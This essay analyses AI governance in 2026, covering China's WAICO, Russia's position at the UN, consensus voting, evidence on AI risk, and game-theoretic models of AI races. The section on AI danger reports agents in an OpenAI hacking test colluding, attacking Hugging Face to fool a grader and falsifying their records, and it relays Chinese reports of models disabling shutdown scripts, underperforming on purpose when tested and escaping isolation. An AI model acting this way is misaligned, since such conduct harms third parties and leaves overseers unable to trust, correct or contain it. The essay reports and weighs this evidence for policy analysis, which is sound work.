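China has also built its own institution. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Laos and Kazakhstan among the founding members. Kazakhstan also signed the September Call, so at least one government sees no conflict between supporting the Call and joining WAICO. By September Fu was describing WAICO to the Security Council as the world's first intergovernmental organisation for AI and inviting more countries to join.

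WAICO is an independent organisation headquartered in Shanghai. António Guterres attended the signing, but WAICO is not a UN body. This is slightly inconsistent with the claim that the UN should be the main channel, and other governments could fairly ask why a Chinese-led group of 29 is more legitimate than a Norwegian-led group of 20. China answers that anyone may join.

WAICO's members say they want to promote cooperation and make AI beneficial, safe and fair. None of the aims Xinhua lists would let WAICO enter a laboratory, test a model or stop a training run. For now, its value to China is probably that it helps Chinese companies and officials shape the standards member countries adopt. The United States hopes for similar influence when it offers its technology to allies.

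### Why the calls for a slowdown looked hostile

On 14 September, two days after Dario Amodei published his essay, reporters asked China's foreign ministry about it. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper sound governance. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) paired his remark with Amodei's argument that a Chinese advantage in AI would endanger US national security. Readers in China therefore read about the proposed slowdown together with the claim that their country was part of the danger.

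Guo said more the next day. According to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), he said that AI was developing "at an incredible speed" and that countries should promptly strengthen safeguards to stop it from getting out of control. He added that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone. He did not say whether Chinese companies should slow down, although he had been asked about that. China Daily's *China calls for open, inclusive AI development for good* (2026) reports that when he was asked about AI governance again on 22 September, the day after Norway and Finland launched their appeal, he answered that China had repeatedly stated its position.

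Chinese officials seem to fear containment, although Guo did not use that word in these statements. The United States began restricting sales of the most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Amodei's plan combined tighter chip controls with a slowdown limited to the American lead, so Chinese officials reading it would see that China was supposed to restrain itself and still finish second. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research group Omdia, said in The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. He called AI a "core sovereignty capability" for Beijing.

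TC260 lists export controls among the safety risks of AI, alongside models that deceive their testers. The committee says that certain countries use technological monopolies and export controls to create barriers to development, which could cut off supplies of chips, software and services. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and losing access to chips is a security problem for a country that imports them.

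China would gain ground if American companies slowed down and Chinese companies did not, yet Beijing did not welcome the idea. This is most likely because officials expected tighter chip controls whether or not American companies slowed down. Warnings about AI's dangers can also make such controls easier to defend, since governments don't want a rival to have a technology that might kill everyone.

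The view that the aim is to contain China is a well-founded response to Amodei, but it fits the September Call poorly. The 20 leaders do not mention China or chips, and do not ask for a slowdown. China's more plausible objection to the Call is that a small group led by two European governments wrote it, which is the method Fu complains about.

### The memory of missing the industrial revolution

Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, gave a historical explanation in a conversation with former Australian prime minister Kevin Rudd in New York on 25 September. He said China had missed the industrial revolution and had suffered more than a century of "humiliation and unequal treaties" as a result. "This time, China has absolutely no intention of missing it again," he said, according to Garekar.

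The unequal treaties began in 1842, after Britain used steamships and better guns to win the First Opium War. It made China open its ports and give up Hong Kong. Chinese schoolchildren learn this history as a lesson about what happens to a country that falls behind in technology. The history also gives China a reason to distrust agreements that stronger powers draft. A treaty that stopped AI development while American companies were ahead might look like another unequal treaty, even if its text treated both countries alike.

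This is a foreign minister's reading of another government, and Chinese officials have a diplomatic interest in encouraging it, though it matches Xi's phrase about historical injustices. The history explains why China wants to keep up, but it doesn't explain why China would refuse to stop if everyone else did. A country that mainly fears falling behind might accept a limit if it could see its rival obeying it.

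### What China has offered to be bound by

China has formally endorsed several international statements on AI. In 2023 it signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the EU recognised that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. China also joined the consensus behind the Global Digital Compact, and in September 2025 its deputy foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, welcomed the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue as "a significant step forward" (Ma, 2025, *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*).

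None of these commitments limits how capable a Chinese company may make a model, and none allows foreign verification. The WAICO agreement is a treaty, but its stated aims concern cooperation. When Sun calls for "universally accepted" rules, he means rules that China has also accepted, but he does not say which ones it would accept. The most promising proposal is in Framework 3.0, where TC260 proposes studying consensus guidelines for dealing with catastrophic risks from AI. China could bring such guidelines to the UN and ask the United States to respond, but so far it has committed only to studying them.

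It would be unfair to blame only China for this, because the United States has rejected international control outright and few governments volunteer for limits that their main rival has refused. But as long as the United States blocks binding rules, China can call for a global framework without finding out what it would have to give up. China's position would be tested only if an American president agreed to negotiate limits and asked for inspectors in Hangzhou as well as San Francisco.

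Even then, open models would be an obstacle to agreement. Many leading Chinese developers release open-weight models, so a rule against releasing dangerous models openly would hurt Chinese companies more than OpenAI or Anthropic, which mostly sell access to models on their own servers. TC260 acknowledges the dangers of open release, including that a developer cannot repair every copy, but correctly adds that closed models are hard for outsiders to audit.

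### China's rules at home

Chinese officials treat loss of control over AI as a real possibility. TC260 published Framework 3.0 on 14 September, the same day Guo complained about fear-mongering. In the preface, the committee says that AI has begun to improve itself at an accelerating rate, and that people need to watch whether its speed and direction will exceed their ability to predict and control it. Two days earlier, Amodei had given much the same reason for pacing AI development.

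The committee also describes reported cases of models altering or disabling the scripts meant to shut them down. Other models noticed that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse, or hid what they had done. One passage describes models breaking out of isolation and intruding on real outside systems to raise their test scores, which sounds much like July's attack on Hugging Face. TC260 wants governments to build monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI always stays under human control. These concerns support Shultz's complaint that Amodei implied, without evidence, that people in China were unconcerned.

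The two sides differ in how much confidence they have in ordinary regulation. Chinese policymakers largely see AI as "a powerful but governable technology", according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). TC260 recommends grading AI systems by risk and testing new ones in regulatory sandboxes, where companies are supervised and allowed some mistakes. If such methods work, a slowdown is unnecessary. TC260 does not show that they would work on a model that hides its abilities from testers, although it describes this behaviour itself.

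Framework 3.0 is guidance, so a developer who ignores it does not automatically break the law. China's binding rules are narrower. The 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI require a company that offers the public a service able to influence opinion to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. This is mandatory testing before release, which the September signatories want and American federal law does not require.

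The tests measure different things, however. Under a technical document that TC260 issued in February 2024, companies must assemble at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90 per cent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The list of risks begins with content that violates "core socialist values", such as incitement to subvert the state, and also covers discrimination, privacy and commercial wrongdoing. A model could pass by declining to discuss Tiananmen Square, even if it were very good at breaking into computer networks.

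The Interim Measures also exempt companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public. If Heron, the imaginary model from the earlier comparison of treaty designs, belonged to a company in Hangzhou, the company could use it for two months of internal research before these rules applied, just as its American counterpart could. Chinese officials have other ways to stop a company they are worried about, and they rarely need to win a court case first. But other countries cannot see when the government uses this discretion, so it gives them no assurance. Sun says China is accelerating its research on AI legislation, and the eventual law could remove this exemption if it covers models still inside the laboratory.

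### Russia's conditions

Russia has no company near the frontier, so a limit on the most capable models would have little direct effect on it. Torre News' *Russia cautions against AI ‘arms race’* (2025) reports that in September 2025 Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Polyanskiy, told the Security Council that an AI race without adequate safeguards could threaten humanity's existence, and that he called for regulation.

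A year later, on 23 September 2026, another deputy ambassador, Alexander Repkin, told the Council what kind of regulation Russia would accept. He said people should control AI, but each state should decide what form that control takes. A report by the Russian legal news agency RAPSI, *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ в ущерб инклюзивности* (2026), lists his examples: more reliable systems, fewer types of target, limits on where and how long a system operates, and the ability to switch it off. Most of these apply to weapons and offer little guidance to developers of chatbots or research agents.

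Repkin also said that international dialogue on AI must be inclusive, take place between states and proceed by consensus. He thought the Security Council was a poor place for it because Western countries dominate the Council and would use it to impose their narrow interests, while Africa, Asia and Latin America have too few seats. The complaint about seats is fair, and many governments that dislike Russia share it, but it also suits Russia, which is a permanent member with a veto.

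Russia prefers forums such as the Global Dialogue. *Individual Countries, Companies Must Not Monopolize AI* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, paraphrases Russia's deputy foreign minister, Alexander Alimov, as saying in July that only the UN could guarantee "the sovereign equality of states and non-interference in their internal affairs". In October he complained to Sputnik about sanctions he considered illegitimate and about the concentration of technology in a few states and corporations. Russia has been under Western technology sanctions since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, so its interest in access to technology is as practical as China's.

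If non-interference means that outsiders may not question how a state controls its own AI, it rules out most of what the September signatories want. An inspector would be interfering, and so would an independent evaluator who told a government that its national champion was unsafe. Russia's position on this point is close to that of the United States. Michael Kratsios objects to centralised global governance and Repkin wants control to stay national, and both positions would leave each state to judge its own developers.

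### What a consensus rule does

Under a consensus rule, a meeting adopts a text only if no state formally objects. States often let a text through while recording their doubts, but one determined government can stop it. In a forum open to all 193 UN members, consensus therefore gives every state a veto, which only five states have in the Security Council.

Under a consensus rule, if each of 193 governments independently had a 1 per cent chance of objecting to a proposal, the proposal would survive about one time in seven. Real governments do not decide independently, and friendly ones can persuade an objector to agree. But negotiators usually win objectors over by weakening the text until the most reluctant state can accept it, so consensus tends to produce agreements with little substance.

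Under such a consensus rule, the United States and Paraguay could have blocked the appointment of the Scientific Panel. Russia and North Korea could have blocked a resolution on the risks of military AI that 165 states supported in committee, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The United States voted for that resolution in 2024 but joined Russia in voting against a similar one the following year, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. These were only recommendations, and a binding limit on frontier AI would be much harder to adopt by consensus. Repkin cited the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons as a success, but they work by consensus and have not produced a treaty.

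A reasonable argument for consensus is that limits on frontier AI would achieve little without the United States and China, even if a majority outvoted them. This justifies requiring the consent of states that have frontier developers, but not that of Russia or Paraguay, because the limits would still cover almost all frontier development if either refused. States that want limits can also avoid a veto by negotiating a treaty among themselves.

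China's wording is more flexible. Guo and Fu ask for a framework based on "broad" consensus, which could mean most states rather than all. In practice China would surely insist on its own consent to any limit, but it would not necessarily let a third country block one.

Russia itself has not always waited for consensus. In November it submitted a resolution on the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue to the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) lists Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors. The committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. Fewer than half of the states taking part voted for it, so it would have failed under the rule that Repkin had recommended to the Security Council two months earlier.

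The resolution's 13 points affirm the UN's central role and call for technology transfer, digital sovereignty and a narrower digital divide. They leave out military AI, and nothing in the reported contents would require any developer to test a model or stop training one. Critics had accused Russia of opening a parallel negotiating track, quoting selectively from the Global Dialogue's summary and focusing too much on open-source technology. Dmitry Chumakov, the Russian diplomat in charge, said he had removed the most contentious passages and had not meant to split the consensus on AI, RAPSI reported. He told Sputnik that Western states had used pretexts to delay decisions on sharing technology and development aid. The full Assembly is due to take up the text in December.

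## How serious the danger is

The September signatories say that AI must remain under human control. Trump calls the fear of an AI takeover a hoax, and China's foreign ministry has complained of fear-mongering. All are reacting to much the same evidence, most of which became public between July and November 2026.

At an event alongside the General Assembly on 21 September, Yoshua Bengio distinguished what scientists know about AI risks from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate" from it. He said experts still disagree about the extrapolations, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*. Scientists now know a fair amount about how AI agents misbehave, but they can still only extrapolate about whether such behaviour could end in a catastrophe.

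### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented case began on 8 July, when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a test of hacking ability, each meant to work alone on its own task. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face. The agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week.

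The test's design accidentally gave many of the agents impossible tasks, and these agents began looking for ways to make the automated grader pass them anyway. Greenblatt's own summary of the inquiry, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), says they had a general-purpose cheat within four hours and then spent days trying to get the grader to accept it. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built the check the agents were trying to defeat.

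Current agents can cooperate for days towards a goal that nobody gave them. The agents joined the attack although they recognised that it was outside their tasks. Some also tried to falsify records of their actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR examined contained small falsifications. But the agents were trying to pass a test, and METR did not find that they were seeking power or freedom from human control. They were also taking part in a hacking exercise, so their behaviour is poor evidence of how often agents doing office work would act this way.

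The inquiry's three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, though they call these agents often unreliable. They did not examine earlier incidents during training or a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. No one outside the company knows the cause of the attack. The Decoder reports that METR has urged independent investigations into whether particular training runs reinforce such behaviour, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Engineers can probably prevent a repeat if the attack resulted from a few broken tasks and one bad training run, but if ordinary training produces agents like these, more capable ones will do more damage.

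One of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". The evidence supports calling it a major warning shot, but the suggestion that it might be the last is a guess.

Anthropic's four incidents are weaker evidence of disobedience. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. A model that believed them would have had little reason to hold back. The incidents are stronger evidence of mistakes by the people running the tests. Anthropic missed one of the four in its first search, which covered about 141,000 transcripts. It found nothing else as serious in a second search of about 481 million, though Claude did part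 of the reading. In August the company raised its rating of the risk that models would tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low", according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026).

### Low risk, for a reason that may not last

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), also from August, argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing their own aims. It says that the models probably cannot do much in secret, and that severe misalignment throughout a model is very unlikely to have escaped notice. If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic thought it only "somewhat likely" that its precautions would prevent catastrophic harm.

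In October, three METR researchers reviewed that case in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was also that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. The review was fairly light because the researchers had only the company's internal report to go on. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing.

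Sceptics of the danger and supporters of the September Call can both fairly cite this review. Independent evaluators looked for a serious danger and judged it low. But a model that is safe because it cannot do much harm becomes less safe as it grows more capable, unless its safeguards improve too, and the companies spend most of their money on making models more capable.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

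How long that reassurance lasts depends on the pace of progress, and the companies' accounts of it conflict.

METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. On benchmarks, the past year brought as much progress as the previous two, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). METR ruled out growth in computing power as the explanation and thought the most likely cause was AI's help with the research. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

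The estimate covers well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, and progress on messier work may be slower. METR's own staff disagreed about parts of the estimate, and outsiders cannot check it properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, and that much of this evidence could plausibly be read in several ways. A government asked to restrain an industry because of this finding would reasonably want to see the redacted evidence.

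In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

OpenAI's figures are more mixed. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It added that overall progress would probably lag behind its measures of coding and experiments. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a separate post on the dangers of this acceleration, asking companies to slow down voluntarily and calling for mandatory safety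 rules.

A November sequel, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), estimated that AI agents completed unaided 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed 75 per cent of the coding tasks involved in running finished models.

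Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration in October. AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

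Some of this conflict comes from measuring different things. An agent can finish twice as many tasks without doubling the laboratory's overall pace, because people still have to choose the experiments and wait for the results. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that a survey of the company's staff provided little evidence about the level of risk. Of the three accounts, METR's estimate for Anthropic probably deserves the most weight, because outsiders made it with unusual access to internal data, but it covers only one company.

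Even if the estimate is right, one doubling does not establish that progress will keep accelerating. If Anthropic stays at twice its old pace, the next three years will bring six years' worth of progress at the old rate. If AI's help makes the pace double again each year, they will bring 2 + 4 + 8, or 14 years' worth. METR raised the possibility of compounding because it found no shortage of computing power or data holding Anthropic back. It cannot yet tell from its data which path Anthropic is on, and the case for acting quickly is much stronger if the pace keeps doubling.

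### The Scientific Panel and its co-chair

The UN's scientists have been more cautious than some of the people who cite them. In its July *Preliminary Report*, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns chiefly that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. The Panel also points out that policymakers need evidence to govern AI well, but may not get clear evidence until it is too late to use it. The Jerusalem Post's *UN panel warns AI could cause catastrophic harm to science* also lists more familiar harms, reporting that people already use AI for misinformation and can exploit it for fraud, cyberattacks and biological threats.

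The argument that evidence may come too late is sound for any danger that arrives suddenly, but it is easy to abuse because it would justify acting against almost anything. It best supports precautions that impose little burden and are easy to reverse, such as testing and incident reports.

Several Panel members objected in September to how people in the industry talk about the danger. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had quit Anthropic, had said developers believed AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Another Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI could kill everyone at more than 10 per cent, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Such percentages are personal judgements, not experimental results. Joelle Barral, a Panel member and Google DeepMind executive, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Maria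 Ressa, the journalist and Nobel laureate who co-chairs the Panel with Bengio, complained that people treat AI risk as either the end of everything or nothing much, when she thought the truth was "far more nuanced and sophisticated".

The Chinese newspaper Global Times covered these remarks under the headline *AI“末日论”被联合国专家驳斥* ("AI doomsday theory refuted by UN experts") (陈, 2026). The experts had criticised the rhetoric without refuting the risk, but the headline made Beijing's charge of fear-mongering look like the UN's view to readers in China.

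Bengio was blunter at the Security Council two days later. He named misuse, concentration of power and loss of control as the main threats, and told ambassadors that "the dangers are real and imminent". According to Stanciuc, he said that the summer's agents "took actions that would be crimes if committed by a human". He acknowledged that many people suspect the companies' warnings are a marketing stunt, but said independent experts had confirmed the behaviour. METR's findings support him on that point, but they do not establish that a catastrophic loss of control is imminent, which by his own distinction is an extrapolation.

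### The sceptical case

Jensen Huang puts the chance of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero. Sceptics can make a better case than that.

Skeptics can start with the incidents, in which people told AI systems to hack things and then failed to contain them. The companies found the intrusions, and the known damage was far short of a catastrophe. Better isolation of test systems, which is ordinary security work and needs no treaty, would have prevented most of it. The agents in July misunderstood their own test and wasted days on a check that apparently did not exist, which does not suggest superior intelligence. To cause human extinction, an AI would need lasting goals of its own, the means to act on them in the physical world, and the ability to defeat everyone trying to stop it. Nobody has observed that combination. The people closest to the evidence, including METR's reviewers, rate the present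 risk as low.

Clément Delangue, whose company was the victim in July, told the Council that fear-based narratives and science-fiction imagery should not drive decisions about AI, according to Xinhua. He was more worried that attackers might have more powerful AI than defenders.

This is a good argument against panic and against claims that extinction is likely within a few years, but a weaker one for doing nothing. Better isolation would help, but two of the leading companies failed to provide it, and no law required them to before the tests began. The agents' incompetence is also only temporarily reassuring if the pace of progress has doubled. Huang's estimate of zero covers only the period to 2030. A treaty can easily take five years to negotiate and bring into force, so someone who agreed with him about 2030 but was unsure about 2035 could still want talks to start now.

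### Why the same evidence supports different policies

Two governments can agree on the probability of a catastrophe and still disagree about slowing AI development. Each is weighing an uncertain disaster against what it would lose by slowing down, which looks close to certain and differs between countries.

Suppose a slowdown would cost a country 1 per cent of one year's national income. If the worst plausible outcome of AI is a cyberattack costing 2 per cent, the slowdown is worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of that attack by more than 50 percentage points, which is hard to believe. If the worst outcome is a permanent catastrophe that the government values at a hundred years' income, the cut only has to be more than 0.01 percentage points. The figures are invented, but they show why the argument over extinction is so bitter. A policy that seems absurd to people who dismiss the possibility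 will seem worth almost any economic cost to those who take it seriously.

An American president may also fear that a slowdown would let China dominate the United States militarily. If he thinks that outcome is half as bad as an AI catastrophe, and that slowing down makes it 2 percentage points more likely, then the slowdown must lower the risk of catastrophe by more than 1 point to be worth it, even before he counts the economic cost. A large probability of AI catastrophe is therefore not enough by itself to justify a slowdown. If slowing down would lower that probability only slightly, because others kept developing AI, he could agree with Bengio about the danger and still refuse to do it.

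Norway and Kenya have no frontier AI companies or lead to protect, so they should want stricter rules than the United States does even if everyone agreed on the evidence. China's technical committee describes many of the dangers that Bengio does but expects regulation to manage them. On that view, a slowdown would seem to sacrifice a lot for little extra safety.

### What would change minds

Taken literally, Huang's figure of exactly zero could not be raised by any evidence. Trump's position is probably more flexible than the word "hoax" suggests. In June his officials blocked two models because of a specific weakness in their safeguards, so they seem to respond more to demonstrated flaws than to forecasts. The finding most likely to change the US government's position would be an attack by AI agents doing ordinary work with their normal safeguards on, especially if they hid it from their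 operators or resisted being shut down. Evidence that AI was carrying out the most important parts of frontier research without people would also weaken the sceptics' claim that the danger is remote.

The Chinese government already accepts that loss of control is possible. Its officials would need to see that risk grading and supervised testing fail on models that hide their abilities. A serious incident at a Chinese laboratory would probably persuade them faster than any American report.

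The signatories should be willing to change their minds too. They ought to be reassured if investigators traced the July attack to a fault that developers then fixed, and if later, more capable models did not repeat it. They should also take notice if METR judged that a model capable of great harm was low-risk because its safeguards worked. Jurkovic and colleagues could not say that about Anthropic's models in July, though they expected later reviews to have different terms of access. A few quiet years would not reassure the signatories much, because the Panel warned that clear evidence may come late.

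## Whether restraint would hand the lead to a rival

Donald Trump and Dario Amodei disagree about how dangerous AI is, but both fear that if America slowed down, China would overtake it. People often conflate three claims behind this fear: that a country loses ground if it restrains itself alone, that it loses ground even if its rival accepts the same limits, and that the rival would accept the limits and then cheat.

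The claim that a state would fall behind if it limited itself alone is the easiest to believe, but it is not an objection to a treaty, because a treaty is meant to bind both sides. The claim about shared limits counts against only some treaties. Fear of cheating counts against any treaty whose parties cannot verify each other's compliance.

### Why rivals race when neither wants to

Political scientists studied this problem long before AI. In his 1978 article "Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma", Robert Jervis argued that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. A government buys tanks in case its neighbour invades. The neighbour cannot be sure what the tanks are for, so it buys tanks too, and both end up poorer and no safer. This can happen even if neither government is aggressive.

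Jervis thought the security dilemma was worst when attack is easier than defence and when preparations for the two look the same. A border fortress causes little alarm because it cannot be used to invade. A model that finds software flaws is more like a tank, which can be used for attack or defence. The model's owner can use it to repair its own networks or to break into someone else's, and a foreign government cannot tell from the model which the owner intends.

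A similar dilemma already affects the two leading AI powers. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* collects expert comments on the leaders' summit of May 2026. One contributor wrote that Beijing worries about American companies developing powerful hacking tools and denying them to China, which would leave Chinese telecoms and infrastructure exposed. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, expressed a similar worry about China in November, when he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

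The security dilemma is a weaker explanation if one side wants to dominate the other, because reassurance would not change that side's plans. Amodei fears that China would use a lead to dominate, and Trump's talk of winning gives Chinese officials some reason to fear the same of the United States.

Joseph Grieco, another American political scientist, gave a different reason for rivals to refuse a good bargain. He argued in 1988 that states care about how their gains compare with a partner's, as well as how much they gain themselves, because a partner may later become an enemy. In his formula, a state values a deal at V − k(W − V), where V is its own gain, W is its partner's gain and k measures how much the gap between them matters to it. A deal that brings one state 5 and its partner 9 is worth 5 to that state if k is 0, but only 1 if k is 1. If k is 2, the deal is worth −3, so the state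 refuses it despite the gain of 5.

Robert Powell replied in 1991 that such gaps should trouble a state only if its partner could turn them into military force at an acceptable cost. A state could probably do this with a lead in frontier AI, at least in cyber operations, so k is unlikely to be zero for either Washington or Beijing. It is presumably much lower between the United States and Canada.

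### A game with two states

Suppose two countries each choose whether to restrain their AI developers or race. The numbers below are invented payoffs for one country, and the other faces the same choice. The order of the payoffs matters more than their exact values.

| | The rival restrains | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 1 |

If its rival holds back, a country gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If its rival races, the country gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by holding back. This is the prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks), uses a similar table to set out the view it later criticises.

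The payoff of 4 is based on the assumption that a country racing alone ends up with a system it can control. Winning is worth less if it might not. If the lone racer's payoff falls from 4 to 2 and the other payoffs stay the same, restraint is worth 3p on average, where p is the probability that the rival restrains. Racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Restraint is therefore at least as good as racing when 3p ≥ 1 + p, or when p is at least one half.

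With that single change, a country does best by matching what it expects its rival to do, so its choice between restraint and racing depends on how far it trusts that rival. A treaty can help even if nobody can punish violations, because it gives each side a reason to expect restraint from the other.

Concern about relative gains can remove the incentive for restraint. In Grieco's formula, a country that races alone and gets 2 while its rival gets 0 values the result at 2 + 2k, where k measures how much it cares about the gap. Shared restraint is still worth 3, since there is no gap. Once k is above one half, racing is again the better choice whatever the rival does. A president who cares a lot about staying ahead of China can therefore believe that AI is dangerous and still want to race.

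The lowered payoff also omits the harm a catastrophe would do to a country that had held back. If any race, by one country or both, instead reduces both countries' payoffs in the first table by D, restraint beats racing when p is greater than 1/D. With D at 2 the threshold is still one half, and with D at 100 a country should restrain itself if there is more than a 1 per cent chance that its rival will too.

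But if the rival is certain to race, a country suffers the loss whatever it does, so D drops out of the comparison and racing is better by 1 even if D is a million. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the same result in a more elaborate model, where the players race however large the shared catastrophe is. Warning Washington and Beijing about extinction may therefore achieve little if each is sure that the other will race.

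The result assumes that the second racer adds no danger. If two hurried projects are more likely to fail disastrously than one, staying out lowers the risk even when the rival races. In this game, staying out is the better choice if the second racer would add more than 1 to the expected loss. *Against racing to AGI* argues that racing sacrifices safety for speed, that its advocates may overestimate what the winner gains, and that a country which races makes its opponents more likely to race. If that last claim is right, p depends partly on what a government says and does, and a president who announces a race lowers it.

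*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. The argument will appeal most to governments that already think an uncontrolled system would harm its owner.

Real governments also meet more than once. Suppose they play the first game repeatedly, and each restrains itself until the other races, and races from then on. A country that breaks the truce gains 1 now and loses 2 in every later round. Neither country gains overall by breaking it if the chance of another round is always at least one third. Trump's remark that whoever wins AI wins implies that there will be no later round, which would remove this reason for restraint. The truce also requires each country to notice when the other has broken it.

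### Racing to the precipice

The best-known model of an AI race comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, then all at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In it, teams compete to build the first transformative AI. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model, each team has a capability c, which represents how quickly it could finish without precautions, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions take time, so each team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.

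The winner's system is safe with probability s. If it is unsafe, every team gets a payoff of 0. If it is safe, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. Teams do not mind who wins when e is 0, and they consider losing as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

In a race between two teams that know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by Δ and sets its safety level at s, its chance of avoiding disaster. The follower can win only by setting its own safety more than Δ below the leader's, so its expected payoff from winning is at most s − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s to the follower, where e is the enmity between the teams. The follower is therefore tempted to cut corners when s is above Δ/e. To prevent this, the leader sets its safety at Δ/e, or at 1 if the lead is large enough. With an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 40 per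 cent when the lead is 0.6 and 80 per cent when it is 0.2. Halving the enmity in the closer race lowers the risk to 60 per cent.

In the model, disaster becomes more likely as the number of teams and the enmity between them increase. More surprisingly, it also becomes more likely as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. In one example, two teams have an enmity of 1, and their capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither team knows either capability, each chooses a safety level of one half, and the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. If both know everything, the average lead is only a third, and the risk averages 67 per cent. Teams that know the race is close have to cut their precautions to win, whereas uncertainty gives them some reason to be careful because they might be comfortably ahead.

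This could justify caution about publishing detailed comparisons of American and Chinese AI models, but it does not justify rejecting inspections. The modelled teams cannot make an agreement, so they can never learn that a rival is keeping one. Knowing that China's best model is two months behind might make an American laboratory hurry, while knowing that China has stopped its largest training runs should reduce the pressure to hurry.

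The model offers some support for preserving the American lead, since a larger lead leaves more room for safety. But a lead makes people safer only if the leader uses it to take precautions, as the leader in the model does. Amodei proposes to do that, within limits. Trump wants to keep the lead but has shown much less interest in using it for safety.

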